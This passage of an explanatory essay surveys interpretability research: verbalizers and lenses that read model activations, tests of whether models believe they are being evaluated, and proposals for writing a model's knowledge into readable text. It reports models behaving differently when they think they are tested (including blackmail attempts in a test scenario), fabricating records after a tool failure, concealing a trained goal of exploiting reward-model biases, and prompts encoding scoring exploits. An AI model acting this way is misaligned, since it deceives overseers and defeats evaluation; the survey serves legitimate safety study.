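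The blackmail test was an exception, because the model mentioned being tested more often than the NLA detected that awareness. A sample of fifty random tokens from a response thousands of tokens long can easily miss the relevant passage. But even the descriptions of tokens next to the model's remarks about a test didn't mention one, so the method can miss awareness that the model openly expresses.

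For the second change, the researchers built a steering vector, a direction they could add to the model's activations. They took the difference between activations from a prompt telling the model it was being tested and those from a matched control prompt. Adding this vector made the NLA's descriptions mention tests more often on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it made them mention tests less often.

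Finally, they asked Claude to make the prompts for 11 evaluations more realistic. One chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were within noise.

### Belief or artificial-looking prompts?

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in the model tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but object that it may not represent the belief "I am being tested". A state that represents artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. The two flagged coding transcripts illustrate the problem, because they were about testing but nobody was testing the model.

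Making prompts more realistic can't answer this objection, because it changes how artificial they look. Steering is somewhat better evidence because the vector came from telling the model about a test. But the vector might only add the topic of testing, which could lead the verbalizer to mention tests regardless of what the model believed.

Researchers would need to vary the model's belief and the prompt's appearance independently to separate the two explanations. Suppose the haulage firm trains its agent on documents stating that orders from Pell & Sons are always drills. It then sends the agent a natural, chatty order from Pell & Sons and a genuine order laid out like an exam question. The state should be active for the first order if it represents a belief about being tested, and for the second if it responds to artificial prompts.

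Even a clear result wouldn't show what the state does. To test that, the firm could next edit the NLA's description of the Pell & Sons order from "this is a drill" to "this is a real order" and add the resulting change to the activation. If the agent had been treating the order as a drill and now books a real lorry, the state also meets the standard of use. Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check for any claim about what a state does. They would first see whether editing the claim changes the reconstruction. If the reconstruction stays the same, the score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, the researcher can use the difference to steer the model and see whether the model behaves as the claim predicts.

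One could also ask the model whether a transcript came from a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question might prompt the model to draw an inference it had not already made, and because a deceptive model might lie. They suggest a verbalizer may report honestly even when the model would not, since the verbalizer's training rewards it for encoding the activation fully. Šekrst and Geld reply that even a full encoding can identify a state without explaining what the state does.

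Descriptions are easier to assess when researchers know what the model did. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a record without admitting it. Some descriptions of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". Only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts without an invented record wrongly suggested there was one. This is better evidence that a description can reveal information the model has but doesn't disclose, because the invented records were meant to pass as real. But the activation might encode only that the tool had failed, and the verbalizer might have inferred the rest.

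### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

If a description explains why a model did something, it should help predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this with naturally occurring behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function for generating random numbers. In 26 of 30 responses, it claimed that the function would return values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

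An AI agent read the original transcript and estimated the probability that a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Other agents could also consult one of three tools up to five times: an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the tools improved the predictions for Gemma or Qwen3-8B. The results were much the same when models from two other companies made the predictions.

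The tools affected the agents' answers, but misleading cases offset the helpful ones. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question. But they explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit did change the behaviour. This is roughly what one would expect from Šekrst and Geld's argument, since "max", "min" and the wrong range help to identify the activation whether or not the text connects them.

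Karvonen and colleagues also revisited four cases, including the replies in Russian, in which an NLA had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The NLA may still have been useful, because evidence for one guess can help researchers decide what to investigate first.

The test is limited because in most cases the cause was in the prompt, where an agent reading the transcript could find it. NLAs may be more useful when training has hidden the cause, as in the audit of the deliberately misaligned model. The researchers also barred the agents from changing the prompt or the activations, since this would amount to running the experiment, so nobody knows how accurate the predictions could have been. They still regard the result as a bad sign for harder cases such as unverbalized evaluation awareness, where there is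 no simple experiment to check the answer.

The activations may not contain the information a description is meant to reveal. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions revealed that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and changing the NLA's design didn't help. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

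### Rewarding true claims

Training could reward truth directly if reconstruction doesn't. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 score each description from 1 to 9 for accuracy, using the text the model had read and several possible continuations. They combined this score with the reward for reconstruction.

When they did this throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims but became vague, even though the scoring instructions told Claude to give almost no credit for vague statements. For example, one source text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy described an academic event involving Korean language or culture in a "likely university setting".

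Using the new reward for only the last 50 steps, after 500 ordinary ones, worked better. The descriptions became substantially more accurate and only slightly vaguer. The NLA got worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations, but its other abilities did not meaningfully decline.

The reward applied only to claims that Claude could check. Claude was told to neither reward nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, so this training does not directly make a statement such as "the model believes this is a test" more reliable. It could make such a statement more persuasive, because a reader who finds every checkable detail correct may also trust the rest.

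Denamganaï suggests adding a reward for descriptions that distinguish true accounts from similar false ones. Researchers can easily write false versions of claims about the text, for example by changing "March" to "May" or "close" to "stay open". But to do the same for claims about what a model believes, they would first need an independent way to tell which version is false.

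## How much of what a model represents can it put into words by itself?

An NLA uses a separately trained copy of a model to put an activation into words. Researchers can also ask the model itself, but its answer may leave out a great deal. Latent knowledge is information that a model's activations carry but that the model does not or cannot report when asked. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of an activation that a model can report, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

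### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is a tool that finds a vector for every token in a model's vocabulary. Adding the vector for "closed" to an activation makes the model more likely to write "closed" at some point, though not necessarily next.

The first step is to measure how a small change in the activation at one layer and one token would affect the model's final-layer activations at that token and every later token. Software computes how fast each entry of those final activations would change as each entry of the earlier activation changed. A table of these rates is called a Jacobian. If raising the third entry of the earlier activation by 0.01 raises the fifth entry of a final activation by 0.02, the table has a 2 for that pair of entries.

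A table from one passage reflects whatever the model happens to be doing there. To isolate the model's general tendency to say a word, the researchers average over tokens and over 1,000 passages:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here *h*(*t*) is the activation at the chosen layer and token *t*, and *t′* is the same token or a later one. This gives one table J for each layer. The model already has a table W that turns a final activation into a score for every token. Each row of the product WJ is the lens vector for one token. Software reads an activation by multiplying its entries by the matching entries of each lens vector, adding up the results for each vector and ranking the tokens by their totals.

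The logit lens does the same without J, which amounts to assuming that the remaining layers change nothing. The two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but the Jacobian lens gives readable words earlier in the network. In roughly the first third of the layers, the Jacobian lens also produces mostly noise.

### Why J-space is not a subspace

Many lens vectors overlap, so a ranking tends to contain several versions of the same word. For a shorter inventory, Gurnee and colleagues approximate the activation by a sum

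h ≈ c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₖvₖ

where each *v* is a lens vector, each *c* is zero or positive, and *k* is usually at most 25. A search algorithm chooses the vectors that fit best. The sum resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, except that every entry in this dictionary already has a token as its name. The researchers call the set of all points that such sums can reach "J-space".

Despite its name, J-space is not a linear subspace. In a linear subspace, such as a flat plane through the origin, adding any two points gives another point in the subspace. Suppose there are only two lens vectors, for "bridge" and "closed", which are at right angles, and we allow only one at a time. J-space then consists of two rays from the origin, and adding a point on one to a point on the other gives a point on neither. The same happens with a limit of 25 vectors when two points use different ones. Without a limit,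 the lens vectors might combine to give every possible activation, because there are more tokens than dimensions.

The same entries of an activation carry both what the model can report and what it can't, so the network has no separate channel for reportable thoughts. Critics complained that the name had led readers to imagine one.

### Reporting a choice and reasoning silently

In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens. When they replaced the "Soccer" component of the activations with an equal amount of "Rugby", Claude answered "Rugby". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, points out that this swap would not have changed the answer if the lens vectors only recorded the model's computation.

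The result is not very surprising, since the researchers had chosen the "Rugby" vector for its tendency to make the model say "Rugby". For a harder test, they built a vector for each concept without the lens, by recording the activation after a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into two parts, its best approximation using 16 lens vectors and the remainder, and gave both parts the same strength. Swapping the first part put the new answer among the model's five most likely words on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so on 5%, and on none when the researchers also stopped the swap from changing the relevant lens components.

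Lens vectors also affect reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Claude completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the lens at the middle layers. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps gave the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

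The model seems to have used the intermediate concept before it had computed the answer, because swapping the concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer directly. The researchers compared the two swaps to check whether the "ant" vector had worked by carrying some of the answer "6" with it.

To test flexible use, researchers swapped the model's vector for "France" with its vector for "China" while it answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Claude answered "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia". This example worked better than most. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. It failed mostly where the lens had found little of the original concept, especially with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or it may represent them with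 vectors that don't match their tokens.

### What the model can do without it

The researchers next removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. Claude could still classify sentiment, judge grammar, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero under the heaviest removal, and its summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. The removal hurt its performance on arithmetic word problems much less when it wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could keep intermediate results in the text.

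Changing how a model represents a fact can also affect some tasks and not others. While Claude read a passage in Spanish, researchers swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". Claude then said the language was French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked. This held across eight passages. One reader who tried the swap did get a continuation in French, so the tasks may not always separate this clearly.

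Another test had Claude continue text with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of how long each line is. Claude broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens, and a swap that turned any count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". The swap now changed its answer to "65". So a state can meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use without being in a form that the model can report, and asking about the same information can put it into that form.

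In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache compare J-space with what people can consciously report. They developed the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems, including those for speech, and they regard the J-space findings as a landmark. They also stress that a report can differ from the process behind an action. A visual illusion can distort what a person sees and reports without affecting how they reach for the object. Similarly, when a language model explains how it added two numbers, its explanation has little to do with how it reached the sum.

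Removing lens vectors also gives evidence about the belief "I am being tested". In the blackmail test, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens before Sonnet 4.5 had written anything. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for these and similar words, the share of responses that called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The internal state therefore affected what Claude did. But the removed vectors included the one for "artificial", so Šekrst and Geld's objection about artificial-looking prompts still applies.

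### Why 7% of the variance need not be 7% of the beliefs

The part of a concept vector that produced most of the effect in the sports experiment carried a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance across concepts and layers. J-space accounted for at most 10% of the variance in whole activations. Variance measures how much the numbers vary, not how many beliefs they encode, so these percentages don't show what share of its beliefs a model can report.

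Suppose one feature accounts for half of an activation's variance but encodes only whether the current word begins with a capital letter. Twenty other features, each accounting for 0.3% of the variance, could encode twenty beliefs about bridges while accounting for only 6% in total.

Later layers can make use of a weak signal if they amplify it. In the middle of the network, the next layer amplified lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions. In a separate test on 90 two-step questions, the J-space part of each intermediate concept accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, while swapping the much larger remainder did so 28% of the time. When the remainder was prevented from acting through J-space, swapping it worked only 6% of the time.

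The other 93% of a concept vector may include grammar and other bookkeeping, as well as further detail about the same concept. It could also include real beliefs, particularly ones that the lens has no token for, but it is not a list of beliefs that the model can't report.

### Concepts with no one-token name

A lens built on single tokens can show a longer expression only in pieces, which the reader has to put together. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and "Arnfield bridge" might appear as "Arn", "field" and "bridge". Gurnee and colleagues have begun to derive vectors for longer phrases but expect the method can be improved.

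In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long suggest that the model's concepts may differ from its tokens. It might have one representation for a dog, where the token list has separate entries for "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien". It might also have a representation for sheepdogs, or separate ones for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. If so, J-space only approximates whatever the model reasons with. They see strong evidence that some representations are especially easy for the model to report and use, but not yet strong evidence that these form a single workspace.

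For a concept with no name, such as one of AlphaZero's, the lens might show a cluster of loosely related words, words that make no sense to us, or nothing. None of these results would show that the concept was absent. Nor would they show that no sentence in current vocabulary could state it, because the lens allows only one token at a time. One critic asked whether the lens would have found non-verbal thoughts if they existed, or had found only words because it looked only for words. Gurnee and colleagues accept that their account may be incomplete in this way.

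Another critic suggested that the lens partly detects words the model is about to write. This is plausible for some examples, such as "realistic" appearing while a model falsified data, but it can't explain "spider", which the model never wrote.

Even a complete list of words would leave out the relations between them. As Chalmers argued about active concepts, it also wouldn't show whether the model believed something or was only considering it. One reader compared this to a law-abiding policeman, who notices opportunities for crime all day. The list wouldn't show how confident the model was either, and Dehaene and Naccache call for tests of whether J-space encodes that confidence.

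### Knowledge that the model doesn't report

A model's activations may contain information that doesn't appear in its answers, even when someone asks for it directly. Bazzani and Mossing tested this with writers' ages, the periods they wrote in, and their native languages. These facts should help a model predict a writer's next words, but its training probably didn't teach it to state them. The researchers used 901 blog posts by people in three age groups, 996 book excerpts from three periods between 1700 and 1920, and 849 English essays by people with nine native languages. They removed texts that gave the answer away.

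The researchers had Qwen3-8B identify the age group, period or native language from the text itself, and separately from only an NLA's descriptions of the model's own activations at four to eight random points in the text. They tried 32 wordings of the request in case the model had misunderstood the question. Under almost every wording, it was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text.

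This is good evidence that Qwen's processing of a text can reveal things that asking Qwen about the text does not. The source of the extra knowledge is less clear, because the verbalizer may have inferred the writer's native language from other details in the activation. The verbalizer also had several chances to describe each activation, and its training taught it to comment on features of a text that help predict the next word. A fairer comparison would give another copy of Qwen similar training in describing the text directly.

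The result also depends on the model. Given only the text, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen, even when Qwen had the descriptions. These facts are therefore not latent knowledge for Opus, and a test of what Opus can't report would need different facts.

### Naming an injected concept

Researchers can test whether a model can report what it represents by adding a known concept to its activations, since they can't be sure what it is "thinking" in ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude that someone might have implanted a thought in it and asked what it detected. They also wrote the start of its answer, which said that it had detected a thought. With nothing injected, the most likely continuation was "elephant". When they added the lens vector for "lightning" while Claude read the request, it named lightning at that point in its answer and did not mention it earlier.

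In one version of this test, Claude named the injected concept in 54% of trials. The researchers then tested the role of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When they switched off the 1% of heads that were best at passing on lens vectors, the success rate fell to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it, so Claude was probably reading the concept from the earlier tokens where the researchers had injected it. Because Claude's answer already began with a claim to have detected something, the 54% measures how often it could name a concept, not how often it would notice one unprompted.

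The researchers also injected the two parts of each concept vector separately. The J-space part led to almost as many correct reports as the lens vectors, while the remainder led to few, even at several times the strength.

One reader of the paper informally repeated this last test on Llama-70B and added an NLA. When he injected only the part outside J-space, the model never named the concept, but the NLA named it almost every time. The NLA gave no false positives in four kinds of control. This is one person's trial with artificial injections, and the NLA might do worse on states that arise naturally.

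### What a model can say and what can be said about it

If that trial holds up, it is a clear example of a state that the model can't report but someone else can correctly describe in a word. The line lengths are similar. Claude used them without having them in reportable form, but anyone could state them by counting the characters. So a model's failure to report a belief is poor evidence that no sentence can express it. The limit may be in how the model connects its internal states to its speech.

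A model may also be able to report something but not do so. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to a model trained, like the one in the NLA audit, to secretly exploit the biases of reward models. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's responses, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared when they applied the lens to a model without that training.

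If the delivery agent says it has no view about the Arnfield bridge, the haulage firm can't tell from this answer whether the agent has no belief, has one it can't report, or is hiding one. The firm could look for the belief with a lens or an NLA, then test whether the state it finds meets the standard of use.

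## Could a readable document hold everything a model has learned?

If the haulage firm trained a model on ten years of council notices, the model would pick up thousands of regularities, such as which contractors finish late and which roads flood first. Reading all of these would take much more work than reading one belief about a bridge. But if somebody could write them all down, the firm could check the document and rely on it instead of the weights.

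In *Learning the prior* (2020), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to search for such a document. He worried that a network could fit past data perfectly using a rule no sensible person would believe, and that nobody would notice until conditions changed. His proposal uses people's sense of what is plausible to choose between rules that fit the past equally well.

### Scoring a text

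Suppose the data are pairs of a question *x* and its correct answer *y*, and *Z* is a text of background information. The method looks for the *Z* with the highest value of

log P(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

P(Z) is the probability a person would assign to the text being true before seeing the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability someone who takes the text as true would assign to the correct answer, and the sum runs over all the data. The formula is Bayes' rule in logarithms, as in Ellis's model of the Number Game, except that Z can describe a whole subject and people supply both probabilities.

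Nobody has to read all the data, because each term in the sum concerns a single example. (This assumes that the examples are independent of one another once *Z* is known.) People still couldn't judge millions of examples under thousands of candidate texts, so researchers would train models to imitate human judgements and use those models in the search. A model that stored extra facts of its own would be worse at imitating someone who knows only *Z*, so the training pushes knowledge into the text rather than into parts of the system that people can't read.

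### Huskies on snow

Barnes (2021), in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, explains a simplified version of the method with dog breeds. The people labelling photos are familiar with dogs but can't name every breed. In the photos that are already labelled, every husky is standing on snow, but in the photos they need to label, some huskies are on grass. One candidate text says that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf. Another says that if the bottom half of the photo is mostly white, the dog is a husky.

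Suppose there are 100 labelled photos, and a person using either text would give the correct label a probability of 0.95 each time. The log probabilities sum to 100 × ln 0.95, or −5.1, for both texts. If people give the wolf text a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the snow text 1 in a million, the log priors are −4.6 and −13.8. The totals are −9.7 and −18.9, so the wolf text scores higher.

The data can also outweigh the prior. If the wolf text is too vague to give a probability above 0.80 per photo, while the snow text gives 0.99, the totals become −26.9 for the wolf text and −14.8 for the snow text, so the search picks the snow text. (All these numbers are made up.) The method therefore works only if the sensible rule can be written precisely enough to score higher than its rivals.

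After the search, people use the winning text to label a random sample of the new photos, including huskies on grass. A final model learns to imitate those labels and then labels the remaining photos. These are the same kind of photos it trained on, so only the people using the text have to generalize from snow to grass.

Barnes acknowledges that in real life one would give the labellers a guide to dog breeds. The method is meant for subjects that have no guide and whose patterns are too complicated for people to work out from a few examples. She describes it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm.

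### From a few pages to a library

Christiano first imagined *Z* as a few pages of assumptions, forecasting models and estimates. But someone who had read a few pages would make worse predictions than someone who had spent years practising on the data, and predictions made using *Z* also have to compete with those of a network trained on all the data. He therefore expanded *Z* into a library, possibly trillions of words long.

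Nobody could read a whole library of text, so a second model would replace it and produce any passage on request. Alternatively, two AI systems could debate a question in front of a human judge, quoting only the relevant passages. *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) compares this to having a few hours with Wikipedia before each answer.

Barnes sees three problems with using text. Most of a long document is irrelevant to any one task, though debate might help with that. Searching for the best document is hard, because a search can't improve text by tiny adjustments. She thinks the biggest problem is that some knowledge may not fit into words at any reasonable length. Explaining how to recognise a breed is probably much harder than showing someone examples. For a blind labeller, the text would have to give instructions for doing arithmetic on individual pixels.

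Her alternative is to let *Z* be a neural network with written annotations, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". The blind labeller could run the network and check which detectors respond. But annotations can be false even when the network performs well. If someone labelled the snow detector "husky", the annotated network would fit the training photos just as well, much as a false description can restore an activation. Barnes hopes people would notice that this "husky detector" responds even when there are no signs of ears, a tail or a fluffy coat, and give the annotated network a low P(Z).

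This version is close to Microscope AI, Chris Olah's idea of training a network, studying what it has learned, and then using that knowledge without running the network on the task. According to Barnes, Microscope AI extracts something readable from a trained network, while imitative generalisation searches among readable things from the start. Both work only if the network's knowledge can be put in a form people can understand.

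Christiano became less hopeful about the library. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a comment from about a year later, in which he expected that *Z* would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary trained network. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, reached a similar view in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022). He thought *Z* would likely end up being the network's weights, with statements produced only when someone asks for them. If he is right, the readable document is a set of answers from a network, and its reliability depends on the kinds of tools researchers already use to interpret networks.

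### Judging the whole document

A person can label one photo using only the passages about similar-looking dogs, but to estimate P(Z) they need the probability that everything in the document is true. This probability will be very low even for an excellent document. A thousand independent statements, each with a probability of 0.99, have only about a 0.00004 chance of all being true. Low values are harmless in themselves, because the search only compares documents with one another. P(Z) is difficult to estimate because real statements are not independent.

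Irving gives the example of four slightly different wordings of the claim that huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like. If each sentence has a probability of 0.9, the probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because they are either all true or all false. Adding the unrelated sentence "Tomatoes are usually red", also at 0.9, lowers it to about 0.8. Multiplying all five probabilities would give 0.59, wrongly penalising a document for repetition.

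Sorting the sentences into groups of paraphrases wouldn't solve this. Irving points out that a language model could probably generate a gradual series of sentences leading from the husky to the tomato, with no clear point where they stop being related.

Contradictory claims can also be far apart in a document. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and higher minimum wages only if it doesn't. Irving doesn't know whether the economics is right, but if it is, a document could recommend the two policies in different chapters and seem reasonable to anyone who read only one chapter. Probabilities can also be inconsistent. Suppose a bridge can close only once, and there are 100 possible closing dates. A dishonest debater could defend a 5% chance for each date separately, although the probabilities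 would add up to 500%. Irving suggests sampling widely across such claims to detect when their total is too high.

Rohin Shah, who discussed the problem with Irving, proposed a debate in which two AI systems keep splitting the document in half until they disagree about a single sentence. Irving replied that this seemed to assume that the probability of the whole document follows from the probabilities of pairs of statements. Shah conceded that a person couldn't immediately judge the last sentence in light of the rest of the document, but thought an ordinary debate could continue from there. Irving objected that neither of them could describe what such a debate would look like. He took this as some evidence that no suitable method exists, or at least that finding one will take work.

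### Twenty facts and a million numbers

When facts depend on one another, even a small body of knowledge is hard to write down. Suppose the firm wants to know which of 20 roads will be shut tomorrow. Giving a credence for every combination of open and shut roads takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, numbers, which would fill about 2,100 pages at 500 numbers to a page.

A shorter account could include only single roads and pairs of roads:

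log p(x₁, …, x₂₀) = c + Σ aᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Each *x* is 1 if that road is shut and 0 if it is open. There is one *a* for each of the 20 roads and one *b* for each of the 190 pairs, which makes 210 numbers. The probabilities have to sum to 1, which determines the constant *c*. The whole account now fits on half a page.

In a comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Irving wrote that he couldn't see how people could understand statistical knowledge without some simplifying assumption, such as that only pairs matter. He thinks people already reason this way, basing an argument on a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through.

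The simplification can hide something important, as *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows with rolls of a four-sided die. A slightly stricter version uses bridges. Suppose a village has three bridges, and each day the council shuts either none of them or exactly two, with all four possibilities equally likely. In a second village, the council shuts either exactly one or all three, again with four equally likely possibilities. Both councils shut each bridge half the time and each pair together a quarter of the time. A summary that records only these frequencies is therefore identical for the two villages, and the formula above gives a probability of 1/8 that all three bridges are shut. The true probability is 0 in the first village and 1/4 in the second.

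Shah worried that an intelligent enough system would find such gaps and use them to argue for false conclusions. Irving answered that a gap doesn't have to grow as the system gets more intelligent. Some numerical methods keep rounding errors within a known limit for every possible input, so even an arbitrarily clever opponent can't exceed it. A readable summary would be safe in the same way if someone could show how wrong it can be and leave a large enough margin for error. Irving agreed that this requires understanding how the assumption fails. He also suggested letting a model act only on the knowledge that people can read.

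### When a short description is enough

One reply to Irving is that the world usually has more structure than the count of a million suggests. Suppose one of the 20 facts is whether it snows, the other 19 are whether particular roads are shut, and snow is the only reason those roads tend to shut together. One number gives the chance of snow, and two more for each road give its chance of being shut with and without snow. These 39 numbers determine the exact probability of every combination. A dispatcher could get most of their benefit from the sentence "The hill roads usually shut when it snows."

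Irving mentions Gaussian processes as a family of cases in which pairwise relationships are enough. Any set of quantities in a Gaussian process jointly follows a normal distribution, so 20 averages, 20 variances and 190 covariances fully describe 20 of them. River levels might roughly follow such a distribution.

In the snow example, the description is short because it names the cause. If snow weren't on the list, there would generally be dependencies among three or more of the 19 roads at a time, and a summary using only pairs would miss some of them. A network may have found a cause that has no name, as AlphaZero seems to have done in chess. A document in current vocabulary would then be longer or less accurate than one with a word for that cause.

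Even the two awkward villages have short descriptions. The council always shuts an even number of bridges in one and an odd number in the other. A rule about three bridges is easy to state in English once someone has noticed it. Short descriptions are much less likely to work when hundreds of weak clues all contribute and affect one another's meaning, as may happen when we recognise a dog's breed at a glance.

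The document also has to match only what the model has learned, which may be simplified. When Shai and colleagues trained transformers on linked processes, the models at first tracked each process separately, although this made their predictions worse. At that stage, a summary that ignored the links would have lost little of what the models had learned, but it would have lost more later in training.

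### Reading knowledge out of weights

A direct test would be to train a model, write down what it learned, give the document to an untrained copy, and measure how much of the trained model's improvement the copy gains. If the untrained copy scores 60% without the document and 75% with it, and the trained model scores 80%, the document has preserved three quarters of the improvement. Recent experiments have run parts of this test.

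The easiest case is knowledge that was already in text. *Project Alexandria* (2025) replaced scientific texts with short structured "Knowledge Units" and had language models answer multiple-choice questions from them. The models did nearly as well as with the original text in almost all cases, and slightly worse on long documents. This is encouraging for facts people have already put into words, but it doesn't test knowledge that a network has learned on its own.

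In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) tried to read new knowledge directly from weights. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B on small sets of questions and answers, each designed to teach one fact or one behaviour, and recorded how the weights changed. They kept only the changes that worked, which for facts meant that the model could now answer a question it couldn't answer before.

They then trained another copy, the Reader, to describe these changes. They temporarily added one set of changes to the Reader's weights and asked it a general question, such as what knowledge it had just gained, without hinting at the subject. The training used over 8,000 facts and a similar number of behaviours. It also included empty and random changes, for which the correct answer was that the model had learned nothing.

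The researchers tested the Reader on changes it had not seen and used another model to judge its descriptions. Even with 100 attempts at each, the Reader produced a correct description for only 2% of the facts and 16% of the behaviours. The researchers had started from a short English description of each fact and behaviour, so the failures come from the Reader and are not evidence of a limit on language.

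The Reader did detect a weak signal. The correct change made each token of the right description about 13% more likely, on average, than a mismatched change of the same type did. For a 20-token description, this makes the whole description about 12 times as likely, which amounts to less than 4 bits of information. That is far too little to pick out one fact from the thousands the model might have learned.

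Chen and colleagues had more success going from descriptions to weights. They used the Reader to find which weights in the original model were relevant to a described behaviour, then removed 0.5% of the rows of weights. With a description of maintaining safety, the model's refusal rate for harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. With a description of relaxing its refusals, the rate fell to 55.4%. These effects are modest, but the method didn't require the Reader to write a correct description.

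### Learning in text from the start

Researchers can avoid this translation problem by having a system store what it learns as text from the start, which is closer to Christiano's approach. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method that stores it in a prompt, the instructions a language model receives before a task. After the model attempts some tasks, a language model diagnoses in English what went wrong and proposes changes to the prompt. The method tests the new versions and combines lessons from the best ones, without changing the model's weights.

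In the paper's comparison, the final prompts scored substantially higher than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights, even though GRPO had 24,000 attempts to learn from. On those tasks, the readable prompts held more useful knowledge than the weight changes.

Other comparisons are less favourable to text. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites one study in which GRPO did better on some tasks, and another in which reinforcement learning was better at finding loopholes in how a task was scored. The paper suggests that a short instruction is enough to do some tasks well, while others may require changes that a search over prompts can't easily find. It also notes that *GEPA*'s advantage may come from its feedback. A written critique contains more information than a numerical reward, so it might help whether the lessons were stored in text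 or in weights.

The clearest benefit of text is that people can correct it. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* applied *GEPA* to tasks whose flawed scoring let a model earn a high score by cheating. The resulting prompts described the cheating strategies in plain language. According to the paper's abstract, published by the research training programme MATS, deleting those descriptions made the model behave better and kept its legitimate improvements. The descriptions therefore affected what the model did, whereas Zhao and colleagues garbled many stored lessons without much effect.

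In the same paper, a teacher model trained by reinforcement learning guided the search for a better prompt. The resulting prompt was readable and had some of the performance of reinforcement learning, so knowledge in weights can at least help to produce a useful text. But such a prompt records only what the search added. The knowledge of English, arithmetic and the world that the model had before the search is all still in its weights.
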